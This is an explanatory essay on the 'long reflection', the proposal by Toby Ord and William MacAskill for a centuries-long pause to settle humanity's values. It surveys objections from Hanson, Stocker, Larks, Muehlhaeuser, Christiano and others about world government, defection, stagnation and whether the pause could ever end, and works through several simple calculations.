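# The long reflection: objections that it is infeasible or would centralize power

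## What the long reflection proposes

The long reflection is a proposed future period, lasting at least centuries, in which people would work out what is worth aiming for before taking irreversible steps. It would begin only after humanity had made itself safe from extinction and comparable disasters. The proposal comes from Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers who helped found effective altruism, a movement concerned with how people can do the most good with their resources. MacAskill described it in interviews in 2018, and Ord set it out at more length in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the risk that humanity will destroy its own future.

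MacAskill's case for the long reflection starts from past moral errors. *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) opens with the example of Immanuel Kant, who argued early for democracy and international cooperation but also ranked the races by moral worth. MacAskill thinks it extremely likely that people today hold equally bad beliefs without noticing. If so, a civilisation that soon spread to other stars would spread these errors too. He also hopes that reflection could be a shared goal, since people who disagree about the best future might still agree to learn more before anyone commits to one.

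### Risk, security and lock-in

Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia would also count.

The dystopian case depends on lock-in, which means that values, institutions or a distribution of power become fixed so firmly that later generations cannot change them. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord gave the example of a small group that lives well and oppresses everyone else, with advanced surveillance, lie detection or genetic engineering keeping the arrangement in place. Ord considers the lock-in itself the catastrophe. He does not call it an existential catastrophe when a civilisation fails to achieve its potential by drifting down a poor path for millions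 of years, if it could still turn back.

Existential security is his term for a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". *What is existential security* reprints an example from the book that shows why "stays low" matters so much. If humanity brought the risk down to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average. If each century's risk were instead a tenth lower than the one before (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), the risks would never add up to more than 10 percentage points, and the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 90.46%.

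### Three phases

In Ord's strategy, humanity first reaches existential security, then carries out the long reflection, then achieves its potential. He compared this order, in a conversation with Wiblin and colleagues, to dealing with a house fire, where the owners first put out the fire and install alarms and sprinklers, then decide what to do with the house, then do it. He reaches this order by adopting what he calls the perspective of humanity, which means asking what everyone would do if the whole species acted as one coordinated agent. He granted in the same conversation that real people are not coordinated in this way and would fight over the outcome.

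The second phase aims for a final answer to the question of which future is best. *The Precipice* gives two fallbacks, both quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022). If moral questions have no true answers, the aim becomes the answer people would converge on through an ideal process of reflection. If people would not converge, it becomes the future that best reconciles the remaining views. Humanity could move on before finishing this work, because Ord asks only for enough confidence in "the broad shape of what we are aiming at" before each bold step. On his account, the reflection could therefore end one decision at a time.

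In 2018 MacAskill described a grander version to Wiblin and Harris, in which humanity would start the reflection with far greater technological power and intelligence than it has now, and 10 billion people would debate what is of value. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, doubts that he meant this literally and suggests that many of the 10 billion might contribute indirectly, by keeping the economy going. MacAskill wanted to fix as little as possible in advance, including the method of moral inquiry, and to commit only to things that look good on almost any view, such as better empirical knowledge, more empathy and more time. In a second interview that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), he imagined AI systems as moral philosophers who would supply arguments, while humans would keep the judgement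 or hand it over very gradually. He thought it reckless to simply tell a capable AI to find out what is right and do it.

### How long it would last

Ord gives the lowest figure. He guesses that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)" on reflection before making major irreversible changes, and longer on questions such as whether to settle other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach anyway. In *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2019), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues wrote of "perhaps tens of thousands of years". They posed the idea as a research question, asking whether humanity is ever likely to be in a situation that warrants such a period and how anyone would carry it out.

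In January 2018, MacAskill spoke of a long reflection lasting tens of thousands of years, and of 10,000 years of debate. By September he suggested perhaps "a million years or something". The EA Forum wiki entry *Long reflection* also cites a 2019 estimate by the writer Wei Dai of thousands or millions of years. These figures reflect a view about how much time humanity can take, and nobody derives them from an account of how fast moral inquiry moves.

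### Why waiting looks cheap

MacAskill argues for the long reflection by comparing civilisation to a person, who should think for a while before choosing a career. He suggests that for a civilisation that may last billions of years, tens of thousands of years are like a few minutes in a person's life.

The arithmetic comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) first gives a reason to hurry, by estimating how many potential lives humanity loses while the stars around it go unused. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. Advanced technology might draw 10^42 computing operations per second from each star, and a human brain needs roughly 10^17, so the supercluster could run 10^38 simulated human minds at once. If each life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10^38 lives. A century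 has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss per second is about 3 × 10^28 lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29. If one counts only biological humans, at 10 billion per star, the loss still exceeds 10^13 lives per second.

Bostrom then turns the argument round. Delay shaves a little off the beginning of a very long future, while an existential catastrophe removes all of it. He concludes that one percentage point less existential risk would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He does not show the working, but it is easy to supply. Let T be the number of years for which the resources last, p the chance that humanity gets to use them, and D the delay, and assume that value builds up evenly over time. The expected value is then proportional to p × (T − D). A delay that raises p by 0.01 pays for itself as long as

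D < 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01).

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and p is 0.99, the break-even delay is exactly 10 million years. Lowering p to 0.5 raises it to nearly 20 million, and a larger T raises it further. The paper's figure is therefore sound and somewhat cautious.

The same calculation applies to the long reflection. If the future lasts a billion years, a pause of 10,000 years uses up about a thousandth of one per cent of it, and a pause of a million years uses up a tenth of one per cent. To justify the pause, a proponent needs only to believe that the reflection would improve humanity's prospects by slightly more than the fraction used up.

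That calculation doesn't support the belief, though. Bostrom compared delay with the risk of never using the resources at all, whereas the long reflection begins once that risk is low. Its benefit has to come from choosing a better future. Whether centuries of discussion would lead to a better choice depends on societies and how they reason, not on the size of the universe. The wait must also be safe. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years, so the argument depends on the order of Ord's phases.

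Bostrom's result holds for views that add up welfare across everyone who might ever live and give later lives roughly the same weight as earlier ones. He says that it changes on a person-affecting view, which counts mainly the people who exist now or will exist anyway. Someone with this view has reason to want advanced technology soon, because it might keep people now living alive long enough to benefit, and a pause of several centuries could lose nearly all the value at stake for them. Bostrom also estimates the loss from only one kind of delay, in settling space. If the reflection held back lasting changes to medicine, cities or family life on Earth as well, the people living through it would suffer further losses that he does not estimate.

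### What Ord says about institutions

Someone would have to maintain the pause. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that humanity usually manages danger by trial and error, and that this fails for existential risks because it may not recover from the first error. He therefore wants institutions that have up-to-date knowledge of coming risks and are able and willing to act decisively. He thinks some risks would require most or all countries to coordinate quickly. His options range from modest improvements at minor agencies to reform of the UN Security Council to entirely new bodies.

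Ord guesses that humanity could reach security more safely with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" than with a world state. These constraints would be enough to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone. Some early writers on existential risk concluded that the danger required a form of world government. Ord notes that many people use that phrase for a politically uniform world with a single point of control. He considers that much more contentious and thinks it might increase existential risk, through global totalitarianism or by permanently locking in bad values.

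Ord's remarks are about the first phase, preventing a catastrophe. He does not say whether the same minimum would sustain a reflection for centuries afterwards. MichaelA argues that the two tasks are roughly equivalent, because a society able to keep existential risk very low has already found ways to stop people from acting alone and making irreversible mistakes. He adds that he knows of nobody who has explained in detail how it would do this.

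In the book's endnotes, Ord suggests minimising lock-in as a possible rule, but notes that a firm commitment to preventing existential catastrophe is itself a small lock-in. He prefers a softer commitment, modelled on a constitution, that later generations could amend only with a large majority.

### MacAskill's version in 2022

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes a stable world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life. This is closer to an open contest between societies than the earlier picture of 10 billion people debating. He wants more cultural and intellectual diversity, and for cultural evolution to lead towards morally better views. According to Reason's review, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he likens this to John Stuart Mill's argument that free expression lets the best ideas win. The review says he also favours charter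 cities, new settlements with their own laws, as a way to run political experiments.

The design includes "fairly free migration", since people who leave one society for another provide some evidence that the second is better for them. He thinks growth and fertility provide no such evidence, because a society may outbreed or outproduce its neighbours without being morally superior. He would therefore prevent any one culture from growing strong enough to dominate the rest economically or militarily. This might require international norms or laws against any country becoming too populous, which he likens to antitrust law. He would also discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in political office, and delay space settlement for many centuries.

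The 2022 version allows a great deal of social change, but it also requires more active policing of the balance between societies than Ord's bare minimum suggests.

### How much change it would hold back

Ord would delay any action that "could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of our future trajectory". His examples include genetically improving human biology and letting people take on a wide range of new biological forms. It is hard to tell from this which actions he would delay, and most of the dispute about the proposal depends on the answer.

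On a broad reading, the long reflection holds back all practically irreversible change, meaning change that people could undo in principle but only with enormous effort. This includes much ordinary historical change, such as a country building its cities around the car over a century. On a narrow reading, the reflection delays only a few radical technologies and choices, such as settling other star systems or redesigning the human body, while ordinary change continues.

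The narrow reading has more explicit support. Ord writes in an endnote that "life and progress in most areas would not be put on hold" and compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran alongside everything else for several centuries. In *Will MacAskill*, a 2022 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill likewise spoke of reflecting before "drastic actions" that might lock in a set of values.

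Other passages suggest the broad reading. MacAskill said in 2018 that humanity should keep as many options open as possible, and that for tens of thousands of years it should avoid "trying to actually build civilization in one particular way". Ord's test also has no threshold, and he does not say whether it covers small changes, none of them bold, that can together settle a large part of the future. The economist Robin Hanson takes the broad reading when he objects that the plan would need a world government.

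Even the examples differ in kind, since a few large, visible projects would begin the settlement of space, whereas millions of parents and clinics could take up genetic enhancement one family at a time. The proponents also differ over enhancement. Ord lists genetic improvement among the steps that should wait, while Greaves and colleagues suppose that people might reflect with the help of "improved cognitive ability", and MacAskill in 2018 counted higher intelligence among the things that are good on any moral view. Ord published a clarification in 2026, and MacAskill now writes of viatopia, his name for a halfway stage from which a society has good prospects of reaching one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The texts of 2018 to 2022, which critics attacked first, allow both readings.

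## The argument that it would need a world government and might never end

Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in an October 2021 blog post. He quoted Ord and MacAskill and took them to mean that humanity should stop irreversible change, talk for a very long time, and act again only once it had reached a strong consensus. He guessed that people who like this idea don't talk enough to social scientists. His argument against the broad reading has six steps.

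1. Many small, local choices are correlated. They move together across people and over time, and so do people's expectations and desires.
2. Within a few decades, correlated choices often add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would cost an enormous amount, even where reversal is possible in principle. Such change is common.
3. Preventing it for centuries would take global coordination far stronger and more intrusive than preventing a few exceptional dangers, such as nuclear war, asteroids or pandemics.
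4. Coordination on that scale deserves the name "world government".
5. People living under it would get used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to see that world as proper and even ideal.
6. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and it might continue forever.

Hanson grants that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to think longer about especially important actions, but he rejects "wholesale prevention" over many centuries. Ord, in a comment under Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), calls the view Hanson rejects a straw man. However, Hanson's concession covers only part of the narrow reading, which limits the areas but still requires centuries.

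### Small choices and large changes

A language can die out in the way Hanson describes. Suppose parents in a small community start raising their children in the national language because it helps at school and at work. Each family that switches leaves fewer people to speak the old language with, so the next family has more reason to switch. After three generations the old language may have no native speakers. The community could revive it, but only with decades of schooling and the cooperation of most families. There was no bold step that a cautious government could have delayed, so to prevent the loss, an authority would have had to influence how parents talk to their children at home.

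A ban on nuclear weapons has far fewer targets, mainly governments and the plants that produce enriched uranium or plutonium. This difference weakens MichaelA's claim that a society able to prevent catastrophes could also sustain the reflection. In the language case, nobody acts alone or makes an obvious mistake, so a system for catching reckless individuals would not catch anyone. Ord's bare minimum of international constraints would also miss such cases.

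Hanson chooses easy examples of existential risk. If a small group could engineer a pandemic in an ordinary laboratory, preventing that would require close monitoring of many people. Bostrom has suggested that dangerous technologies might call for "greatly amplified capacities for preventive policing and global governance". Achieving existential security could therefore bring some of the intrusion Hanson fears before any reflection began.

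The label "world government" matters less than the powers involved. A network of treaties might avoid the single point of control that worries Ord, but if the treaties let outsiders regulate daily life in every country, people would face much the same interference. A strong military advantage for defenders would protect a country that refused some change from neighbours that adopted it, but it would not stop the neighbours from adopting it. So Hanson's fourth step holds on the broad reading.

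His fifth step also shows that the broad reading contradicts itself. Preventing all large changes for centuries would itself change society enormously, including people's attitudes toward change, and this would be very hard to undo. A policy of preventing every practically irreversible change would therefore cause one, so proponents have to choose which changes to delay.

### Whether humanity could reach the starting point

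Felix Stocker had questioned the order of Ord's phases more than a year earlier, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker 2020). Stocker asks whether humanity can eliminate existential risks "without taking any momentous and irreversible decisions". If it cannot, it must take those decisions before the period meant for thinking about them. The EA Forum wiki entry, which attributes the objection to both Stocker and Hanson, lists space colonisation, global governance and cognitive enhancement as such decisions. Reducing risk and keeping moral options open also trade off against each other throughout, according to the entry, so dividing the strategy into two stages may make no sense.

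Space settlement shows the conflict. People living on other worlds could survive a disaster that killed everyone on Earth, which is a reason to settle them early. MacAskill would wait, because the first settlers may fix the values of everyone who comes after them. Settling early for safety would therefore give up some of humanity's chance to choose those values carefully.

Stocker's objection applies to both the narrow and the broad reading, since even a short list of delayed choices might include some that security requires. How strong the objection is depends on how much security humanity needs before the long reflection starts. Yannick Muehlhaeuser works out a very strict standard in *Investigating the Long Reflection* (2023). If humanity could survive until the last stars burn out, in about 10^14 years, then keeping the total risk to 0.1% would mean an average annual risk of 10^-17. He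 considers it more realistic to aim for a risk that declines over time, so that the total stays bounded.

The reflection itself could tolerate much more risk. Over 10,000 years, a total risk of 0.1% allows an annual risk of about 10^-7, ten billion times higher than Muehlhaeuser's figure. Humanity might reach that level with fewer momentous decisions and leave the rest for later. A strict treaty on engineered pathogens, for example, would decide part of how the world governs itself but leave open whether to settle other galaxies and what to do there. Stocker's point is a good reason to doubt a clean break between the phases, but it does not show that nothing important would remain to decide.

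### Who would break the pause

Stocker also doubts that humanity could sustain the reflection for 10,000 years. In the passages that Hanson quotes, Stocker argues that it would take radically different political structures, "perhaps a global government, or a global hegemon" (a single dominant state). Many people would have to sacrifice short-term gains, and authoritarian institutions would have to stop them from "acting in their own rational self-interest".

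Stocker's worry about people who deliberately break the rules applies more easily to the narrow reading than Hanson's worry about changes that nobody plans. Delaying even one technology means that someone who wants it must go without.

Muehlhaeuser describes several kinds of actors who might refuse to join the reflection or might defect from it. Some care only about their own preferences and see no reason to reflect on them. Fanatics may think it very unlikely that reflection would change their minds. Others may join but defect when they realise the debate is going against them, or defect early because they expect to gain more resources that way than in open competition or after the reflection. A few may value war and competition for their own sake and prefer to settle the future that way.

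He sees a conflict between open debate and the enforcement needed to stop defectors. Neither very strict nor very loose enforcement can be relied on to stop defection, because people who fear control will leave if it is too strict, and people who fear dangerous groups may try to disarm those groups on their own if it is too loose. Scientific research makes this harder, because a society studying its options may discover things that would be catastrophic in the wrong hands.

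The temptation varies greatly between technologies. In the EA Forum discussion of Hanson's post, one commenter imagined a government that funded Alzheimer's research but banned for millennia everything that extended life beyond 120 years, while humanity decided whether it wanted an ageless society. The commenter found this unrealistic but thought that people could delay technologies that are expensive and offer individuals little. By that test, settling distant galaxies would be fairly easy to postpone, while the genetic improvements on Ord's list would be hard to postpone.

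Restrictions on space settlement have a different weakness, because a single breach may be enough to defeat them. Muehlhaeuser describes small self-replicating probes that could reach another star system, use its energy to multiply, and become very hard to dislodge. As an illustration, if the chance of a successful unauthorised launch were the same every year, the authorities would have to keep it below about one in 9,500 to have a 90% chance of no such launches in 1,000 years, and below about one in 95,000 for 10,000 years. This would still be much less intrusive than policing ordinary social change, since inspectors could watch launch sites without entering anyone's home, but they could let almost no unauthorised launches through.

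Muehlhaeuser thinks the long reflection is unlikely to happen, though he does not put the chance near zero. Modern states already coordinate on a scale that would have seemed impossible a thousand years ago. He also expects that advanced AI could create so much wealth that every group would gain from a peaceful settlement. That wealth would make waiting more comfortable, but it would also make unauthorised launches cheaper, and a group that wanted a whole galaxy would still have a reason to go first.

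### Whether a veto could keep it going forever

Hanson's last step assumes that ending the reflection would require a strong consensus, but Ord does not set any such voting rule. However, Ord would require a large majority to amend the commitment to prevent existential catastrophe, which would give a minority some power to block changes. A similar rule for the reflection would create the veto that Hanson describes.

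Much then depends on the rule and on people's attitudes. Suppose that 20 blocs of countries vote on whether to end the regime, and that each bloc agrees with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If all 20 must agree, a vote passes with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the blocs keep voting and each vote is independent of the earlier ones, the regime ends after about eight votes on average, or about 82 years at one vote per decade.

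The table extends the example to lower levels of support and to a rule under which 14 of the 20 blocs are enough.

| Chance that each bloc agrees | Chance that all 20 agree | Average wait under unanimity, one vote per decade | Chance that at least 14 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 82 years | 99.8% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 870 years | 91% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 12,500 years | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 10 million years | 6% |

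Even under unanimity, a veto alone does not make the regime permanent. If support for ending it stays at 90%, the regime ends within a few generations. It can be permanent only if one bloc never gives in or support declines over a long period, so the argument depends heavily on Hanson's fifth step, in which people come to prefer the static world. Under unanimity, a drop in support from 90% to 70% multiplies the expected wait by about 150. The same drop matters little under the 14-bloc rule, where seven blocs would have to be permanently opposed to stop every vote.

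Real votes would not be independent, and Hanson himself says in his first step that choices are correlated. If blocs tend to change their minds together, unanimity becomes easier to reach in any one vote. But if each bloc tends to keep its opinion, a failed vote makes the next failure more likely, and repeated voting helps much less than the table suggests.

Hanson gives no evidence for how strongly people would come to prefer the static world. Some EA Forum commenters defended the feasibility of a long pause by noting that most human societies changed very slowly before the Industrial Revolution and that people often prefer things as they are. Those societies lacked the means to change quickly, so they are weak evidence that a technologically advanced society could remain static. The point about preferences also supports Hanson's argument, because if people readily accept a static world,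 the reflection becomes harder to end as well as easier to sustain.

The claim that nobody could sustain the reflection is also in tension with the claim that it would last forever. A regime that needs constant policing in every country is likely to break down eventually. It could last indefinitely only if people grew comfortable enough with it that the policing got easier. That could happen, but anyone who argues that the regime would be permanent has to explain how it would survive its first few centuries, while few people are used to it.

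Stocker suggests a simpler reason why the reflection might not end. If people could really carry on a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years, he asks, "why would we ever want to stop?" *Reading List Preview* adds that if the aim is a final answer, nobody may be able to tell when the process is complete. Ord's fallback of reconciling the remaining views offers one way out. In a note that the same post describes, he considers letting different worldviews divide the galaxies between them. People could then proceed without agreeing on what is valuable, though they would still have to agree on the division.

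Because the reflection might never end, Muehlhaeuser wants a way out planned before it begins. He thinks humanity should prepare above all for the case in which views neither converge nor become compatible. A fixed time limit would guarantee an end, but nobody can know in advance how much time is enough, so he would also measure how much people still change their minds in response to new information and arguments, and continue the reflection while they do. If that fails, the parties could fall back on an arrangement they agreed at the start, either dividing resources by a set method or giving control to whichever coalition wins a vote.

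A deadline reverses the effect of a veto. When the reflection ends by default, a small group can block an extension but cannot keep the regime going. But later generations might repeal the deadline. If a simple majority is enough to do so, and most people have come to love the static world, they will repeal it. If repeal is impossible, the founders have locked in a decision for people who may have good reasons to want more time. Requiring a large majority for repeal would be a compromise that leaves some of both risks.

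### The argument on the EA Forum

Stefan Schubert posted extracts from Hanson's article on the EA Forum in October 2021. One reply proposed that the long reflection could permit many changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as people could reverse them in principle and a commitment to seeking the truth still guided society's long-term direction. Hanson answered that how reversible a change is depends on the cost and coordination needed to reverse it. If one allows enough of both, he wrote, it is unclear that any choice is irreversible, apart from total extinction.

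His answer goes slightly too far. Muehlhaeuser points out that the universe is expanding and nothing travels faster than light, so an object sent away fast enough eventually passes beyond anyone's reach. No amount of money or cooperation would bring it back. Some acts short of extinction are therefore truly irreversible, and a rule could forbid them without regulating ordinary life. But such a rule would leave out much of what Ord wants to delay. For example, later generations might be able to undo genetic changes to the human body at great expense. To include such changes, the rule would have to set a limit on the cost of reversal, and Hanson is right that any limit is a matter of degree.

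Other commenters accepted that the long reflection might be grim but thought the likely alternatives were worse, such as AI destroying humanity, or economic competition reshaping minds until little of what people now value remains. Someone else objected to the first comparison because the long reflection would begin after humanity had dealt with such dangers, and so could not prevent them. On this view, the long reflection should be compared with a humanity that is already safe and goes ahead without a pause.

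For Hanson, that alternative might include the world he describes in his book *The Age of Em*, in which brain emulations, computer simulations of particular human brains, work, compete and copy themselves. Hanson told the forum that he would prefer an unconstrained version of this world to an eternal long reflection, and that it probably contains more of what he values than today's world does. Several commenters considered the same future a disaster.

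A simple calculation helps separate these disagreements. Let q be the probability that the reflection never ends. Let G be how much better the future would be with a reflection that ends than with no pause, and let L be how much worse it would be with one that never ends. The pause is worth it when (1 − q) × G is greater than q × L. If G and L are both positive, this means that q must be less than G / (G + L). For example, if L is nine times G, q must be below 10%.

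The size of q is a factual matter, and most of Hanson's argument bears on it. L depends largely on a person's values. Someone who expects a world of competing emulations if there is no pause, and thinks that world would be worse than endless debate, has a negative L and no reason to fear a permanent pause. That person could still accept everything Hanson says about correlated choices and world government. G depends on both facts and values, because it combines how far reflection would change humanity's choices with how much those changes are worth. Hanson also doubts that G is large. He told the forum that he lacked confidence that constraints imposed after a long reflection would improve an age of emulations or the ages after it. If L is positive and G is zero, any chance of an endless reflection makes the pause a bad bet.

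## The argument that a static society would think worse

Hanson doubted that a long reflection would improve the future much, but a reflection could also make the future worse. If a pause damages people's ability to reason, they may end it with worse values than they had at the start. G, the benefit of a reflection that ends, would then be negative.

The EA Forum writer Larks makes this case in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022). Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) groups it with Hanson's post among the criticisms of the idea. Larks grants that humanity could set up the pause and asks whether people would find the truth during it. Larks deliberately attacks a harsh interpretation of *What We Owe the Future*, in which the long reflection holds back economic growth as well as space settlement. MacAskill does not say that growth must stop, but Larks thinks later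 generations might choose this version if nobody argued against it, and that a ban on settling other stars would eventually limit growth anyway. The argument therefore applies mainly to this broad reading.

### How competition tests beliefs

Larks thinks people reason better when they suffer for their mistakes. A tribe with self-destructive customs eventually hunts too badly to feed itself, and a firm that misjudges its customers loses them to one that understands them. Larks's example of life without this pressure is Japan under sakoku, the policy that closed the country to most foreign contact from the 1630s to the 1850s. Larks knows of no great advance that came from this period. The example is weak evidence because Japan had an active internal economy throughout, and Larks does not compare it with similar countries that stayed open.

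One objection is that moral beliefs aren't tested this way, since no firm goes bankrupt for having the wrong view of animal suffering. Larks answers that some moral truths may depend on facts. For example, the value of autonomy may depend on what happens when people are free to choose. Larks also argues that practical work trains habits that help in moral philosophy, such as following a chain of logic or taking a new argument seriously. Larks finds this second answer more convincing but offers no evidence that the habits carry over.

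Larks also draws on Richard Dawkins's notion of a meme, an idea that passes from person to person and competes with others for believers. Some memes spread because they help believers survive and prosper, and others because people examine them and judge them true. But a meme can also spread because it is fun to believe, makes believers look good, helps them claim resources as a group, or stigmatises anyone who doubts it. In a society with little war, capped populations and no space settlement, survival pressure would weed out fewer bad ideas. People would still examine ideas, but Larks fears that those that are catchy or socially useful to their believers would win.

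Larks's main example is the university, where Larks argues that "woke" ideas became more entrenched than in business. A firm that cares more about its employees' beliefs than their productivity loses money, on this account, while academics depend on their colleagues' opinions and face few consequences for bias in hiring or publication. Larks gives no figures for this, and whether the ideas are mistaken is itself a moral dispute. Profit also shows only whether customers will pay for a product, and a firm can prosper for decades by selling something harmful. Removing commerce would therefore weaken the testing of practical beliefs more than that of moral ones.

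MacAskill would discourage lying and brainwashing during the reflection. Larks replies that the worst problems in universities are subtler, such as when researchers rerun an analysis until it gives the result they expected, or avoid a line of thought because it might lose them friends. These failures are already common in growing, competitive economies, so they count against pausing only if a pause would make them worse.

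### Fighting over shares

In a growing economy, everyone can become richer at once. If total output stays fixed, one person can gain only if someone else loses, so Larks expects people to put less effort into producing things and more into politics. Moral language is useful in such fights, because a group that persuades others it deserves more may get more. The result would be propaganda by people who had already decided that they deserved more, so a society could produce a great deal of moral argument without learning much.

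This objection is strongest against a pause that stops growth at the outset. Over a very long period, growth would slow even without a pause. An economy that grows by 2% a year becomes about 20,000 times larger in 500 years and about 10^86 times larger in 10,000 years, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Settling space would not sustain that rate, because even at the speed of light settlers could reach only part of our galaxy in 10,000 years. People also compete for status and power, and growth does little to make these less scarce.

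### Migration as a test of societies

In MacAskill's 2022 version, migration would replace some of the missing feedback. Larks agrees that moving is credible evidence of what people prefer, because it is such a burden, and notes that communist states had to keep their people in at gunpoint. But a society can attract migrants and still be unable to survive without its neighbours.

Larks imagines a society with a high birth rate whose people move to a slightly happier one that has no children. For example, each generation of 10 million people in the fertile society might raise 20 million children, half of whom move to the childless society as adults. Both populations stay at 10 million. The childless society gains 10 million migrants every generation and loses none, so it looks better by this measure. If the fertile society disappeared, the childless one would be empty within a lifetime.

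The example shows that net migration is a bad guide to which society the rest of the world should copy. It does not refute MacAskill's more modest claim that moving is good for the migrants, because the migrants in the example do benefit.

The population caps MacAskill considers cause a further problem. Larks suggests that the United States and its close allies might already be able to conquer the world, which is the kind of dominance the caps are meant to prevent. If the long reflection began tomorrow, the US might have to stop immigration at once, and migration would no longer show how attractive the country was. If people expected a country to reach its cap, they might all rush to enter first, as savers rush to withdraw their money in a bank run. Larks adds that the comparison with antitrust law fails, because American and European law let a firm become a monopoly by being better than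 its rivals and forbid only unfair methods.

Governments could count applications to move instead of moves, but applying is easier than moving, so applications are weaker evidence. These are flaws in one design for the long reflection, and a different design could avoid the caps. Countries also restrict migration today, so migration would be an imperfect test even without a pause.

### Reflecting while expanding

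Larks proposes that humanity reflect while the economy grows and people settle other galaxies, instead of finishing its reflection first. If moral progress turned out to be impossible, people would at least have made physical progress. The need to compete and survive might also keep their values from drifting too far.

This plan gives people more feedback from the world but makes some mistakes impossible to correct. In the discussion under Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), one commenter points out that unrestrained competition would probably lead people to send ships out as fast as possible, some of them to places from which they could never again communicate with the others. If people on Earth later discovered a serious moral error, they could not tell those settlers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimates that each year of delay would lose society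 about a billionth of the future's value, as it would if the future lasted a billion years. If that is right, the case for settling early rests almost entirely on Larks's claim that people would reason better along the way.

Christiano thinks competition distorts deliberation by pushing people to adopt whatever ideologies spread best, whether or not they would endorse them on reflection. By deliberation he means thinking, learning about the world and resolving disagreements, and by competition he means activities such as making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Larks expects catchy ideas to win when competition stops, whereas Christiano expects them to win while it continues. Both are partly right. A country at war benefits when its army has accurate maps, but also when its population believes that its enemies deserve to die.

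Christiano thinks pausing competition would be hard, because it would mean halting any economic development that might later give someone an advantage. He would rather separate competition from reflection. AI systems that reliably served their owners would earn money and provide protection while people thought about their values at their own pace. Once people knew what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use the resources. He expects the separation to be incomplete, since people who learn from each other can also manipulate each other.

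He also accepts much of Larks's point and calls competition "an important sanity-check on our deliberation". If resources no longer depended on how well people reasoned, a community with terrible habits of thought could keep its share forever and spend it on projects nobody really likes. He would therefore keep some safe kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

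Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, asked whether people had learned to deliberate only because of competition. On Dai's account, the reasoning norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and raise living standards. Without that pressure, norms might drift at random, as clothing fashions do. Christiano answered that he saw little evidence for permanent backsliding, and that violence and insecure property seem essential to many cases of backsliding that do occur.

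Dai thought that failures of deliberation would probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that easy failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, would destroy 10%, and hard ones another 10%. He thought competition might halve the easy failures but would do little about most of the hard ones. On his numbers, competitive discipline saves about five percentage points, so a pause improves deliberation overall if competition's distortions destroy more than that. Neither offers a way to measure those distortions.

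Christiano thinks most of the first 10% would come from people locking in a bad view before they had time to abandon it. He would restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. His proposal is close to the narrow reading and would leave most competition in place.

### Moral philosophy without experience or urgency

In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Stocker doubts that people could solve moral philosophy "just by doing it in a vacuum". The broad reading creates something like a vacuum by removing most of the new situations people might learn from. The narrow reading leaves ordinary life alone but delays the technologies that humanity would be trying to judge. For example, a society that had never let anyone live beyond 120 would have to imagine what an ageless society was like.

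A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* describes a high-school student who wants to be a doctor, trains for more than ten years, and discovers in the first month of work that the job is awful. The commenter suggests taking a small step, seeing what happens, and then deliberating about the next one. This would work for a medical treatment that a few volunteers could try and then stop, but not for a fleet of self-replicating probes, because the trial itself would be irreversible. Stocker's objection is therefore a reason to allow small trials during a pause.

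Stocker also doubts that there is a single best future to discover. Lukas Gloor gives a reason for this doubt in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. Gloor argues that a person's values may be under-defined, so that different ways of reflecting lead the same person to different conclusions, with no fact about which is correct. Even the order in which someone meets the arguments might change the result. If so, the design of a long reflection would partly decide its outcome, and the people who chose the design would have unusual influence over the future. Going ahead without a pause wouldn't make the order irrelevant, because people would still act on values shaped by the order in which they happened to learn things. But if values are under-defined, we should expect less benefit from waiting, unless reflection can at least rule out futures that nearly everyone would regret.

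Gloor adds that many dedicated altruists form their values out of something like desperation about the state of the world. In a society that has dealt with poverty, disease and factory farming, fewer people would build their identities around solving such problems, and reflection might feel more like writing a novel than carrying out a mission. Gloor presents this as a change to be aware of, neither good nor bad in itself. The change comes mostly from safety and comfort, so a humanity that reached existential security and went straight on to settle space would experience much of it too.

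### A revolution during the wait

Dai once thought that if the world could coordinate on AI, it could spend centuries or millennia working out how to build it well. In *AI Alignment Open Thread October 2019*, he explained why he had become more pessimistic. Moral change often seemed to him to come from unstable social dynamics, in which people compete to display whichever virtue is in fashion, rather than from philosophers gradually approaching the truth. His father had lived through China's Cultural Revolution, the decade of political persecution that Mao Zedong launched in 1966, and had warned him to look out for the next one. Dai used to think it was crazy to worry about this in the West, but he had changed his mind.

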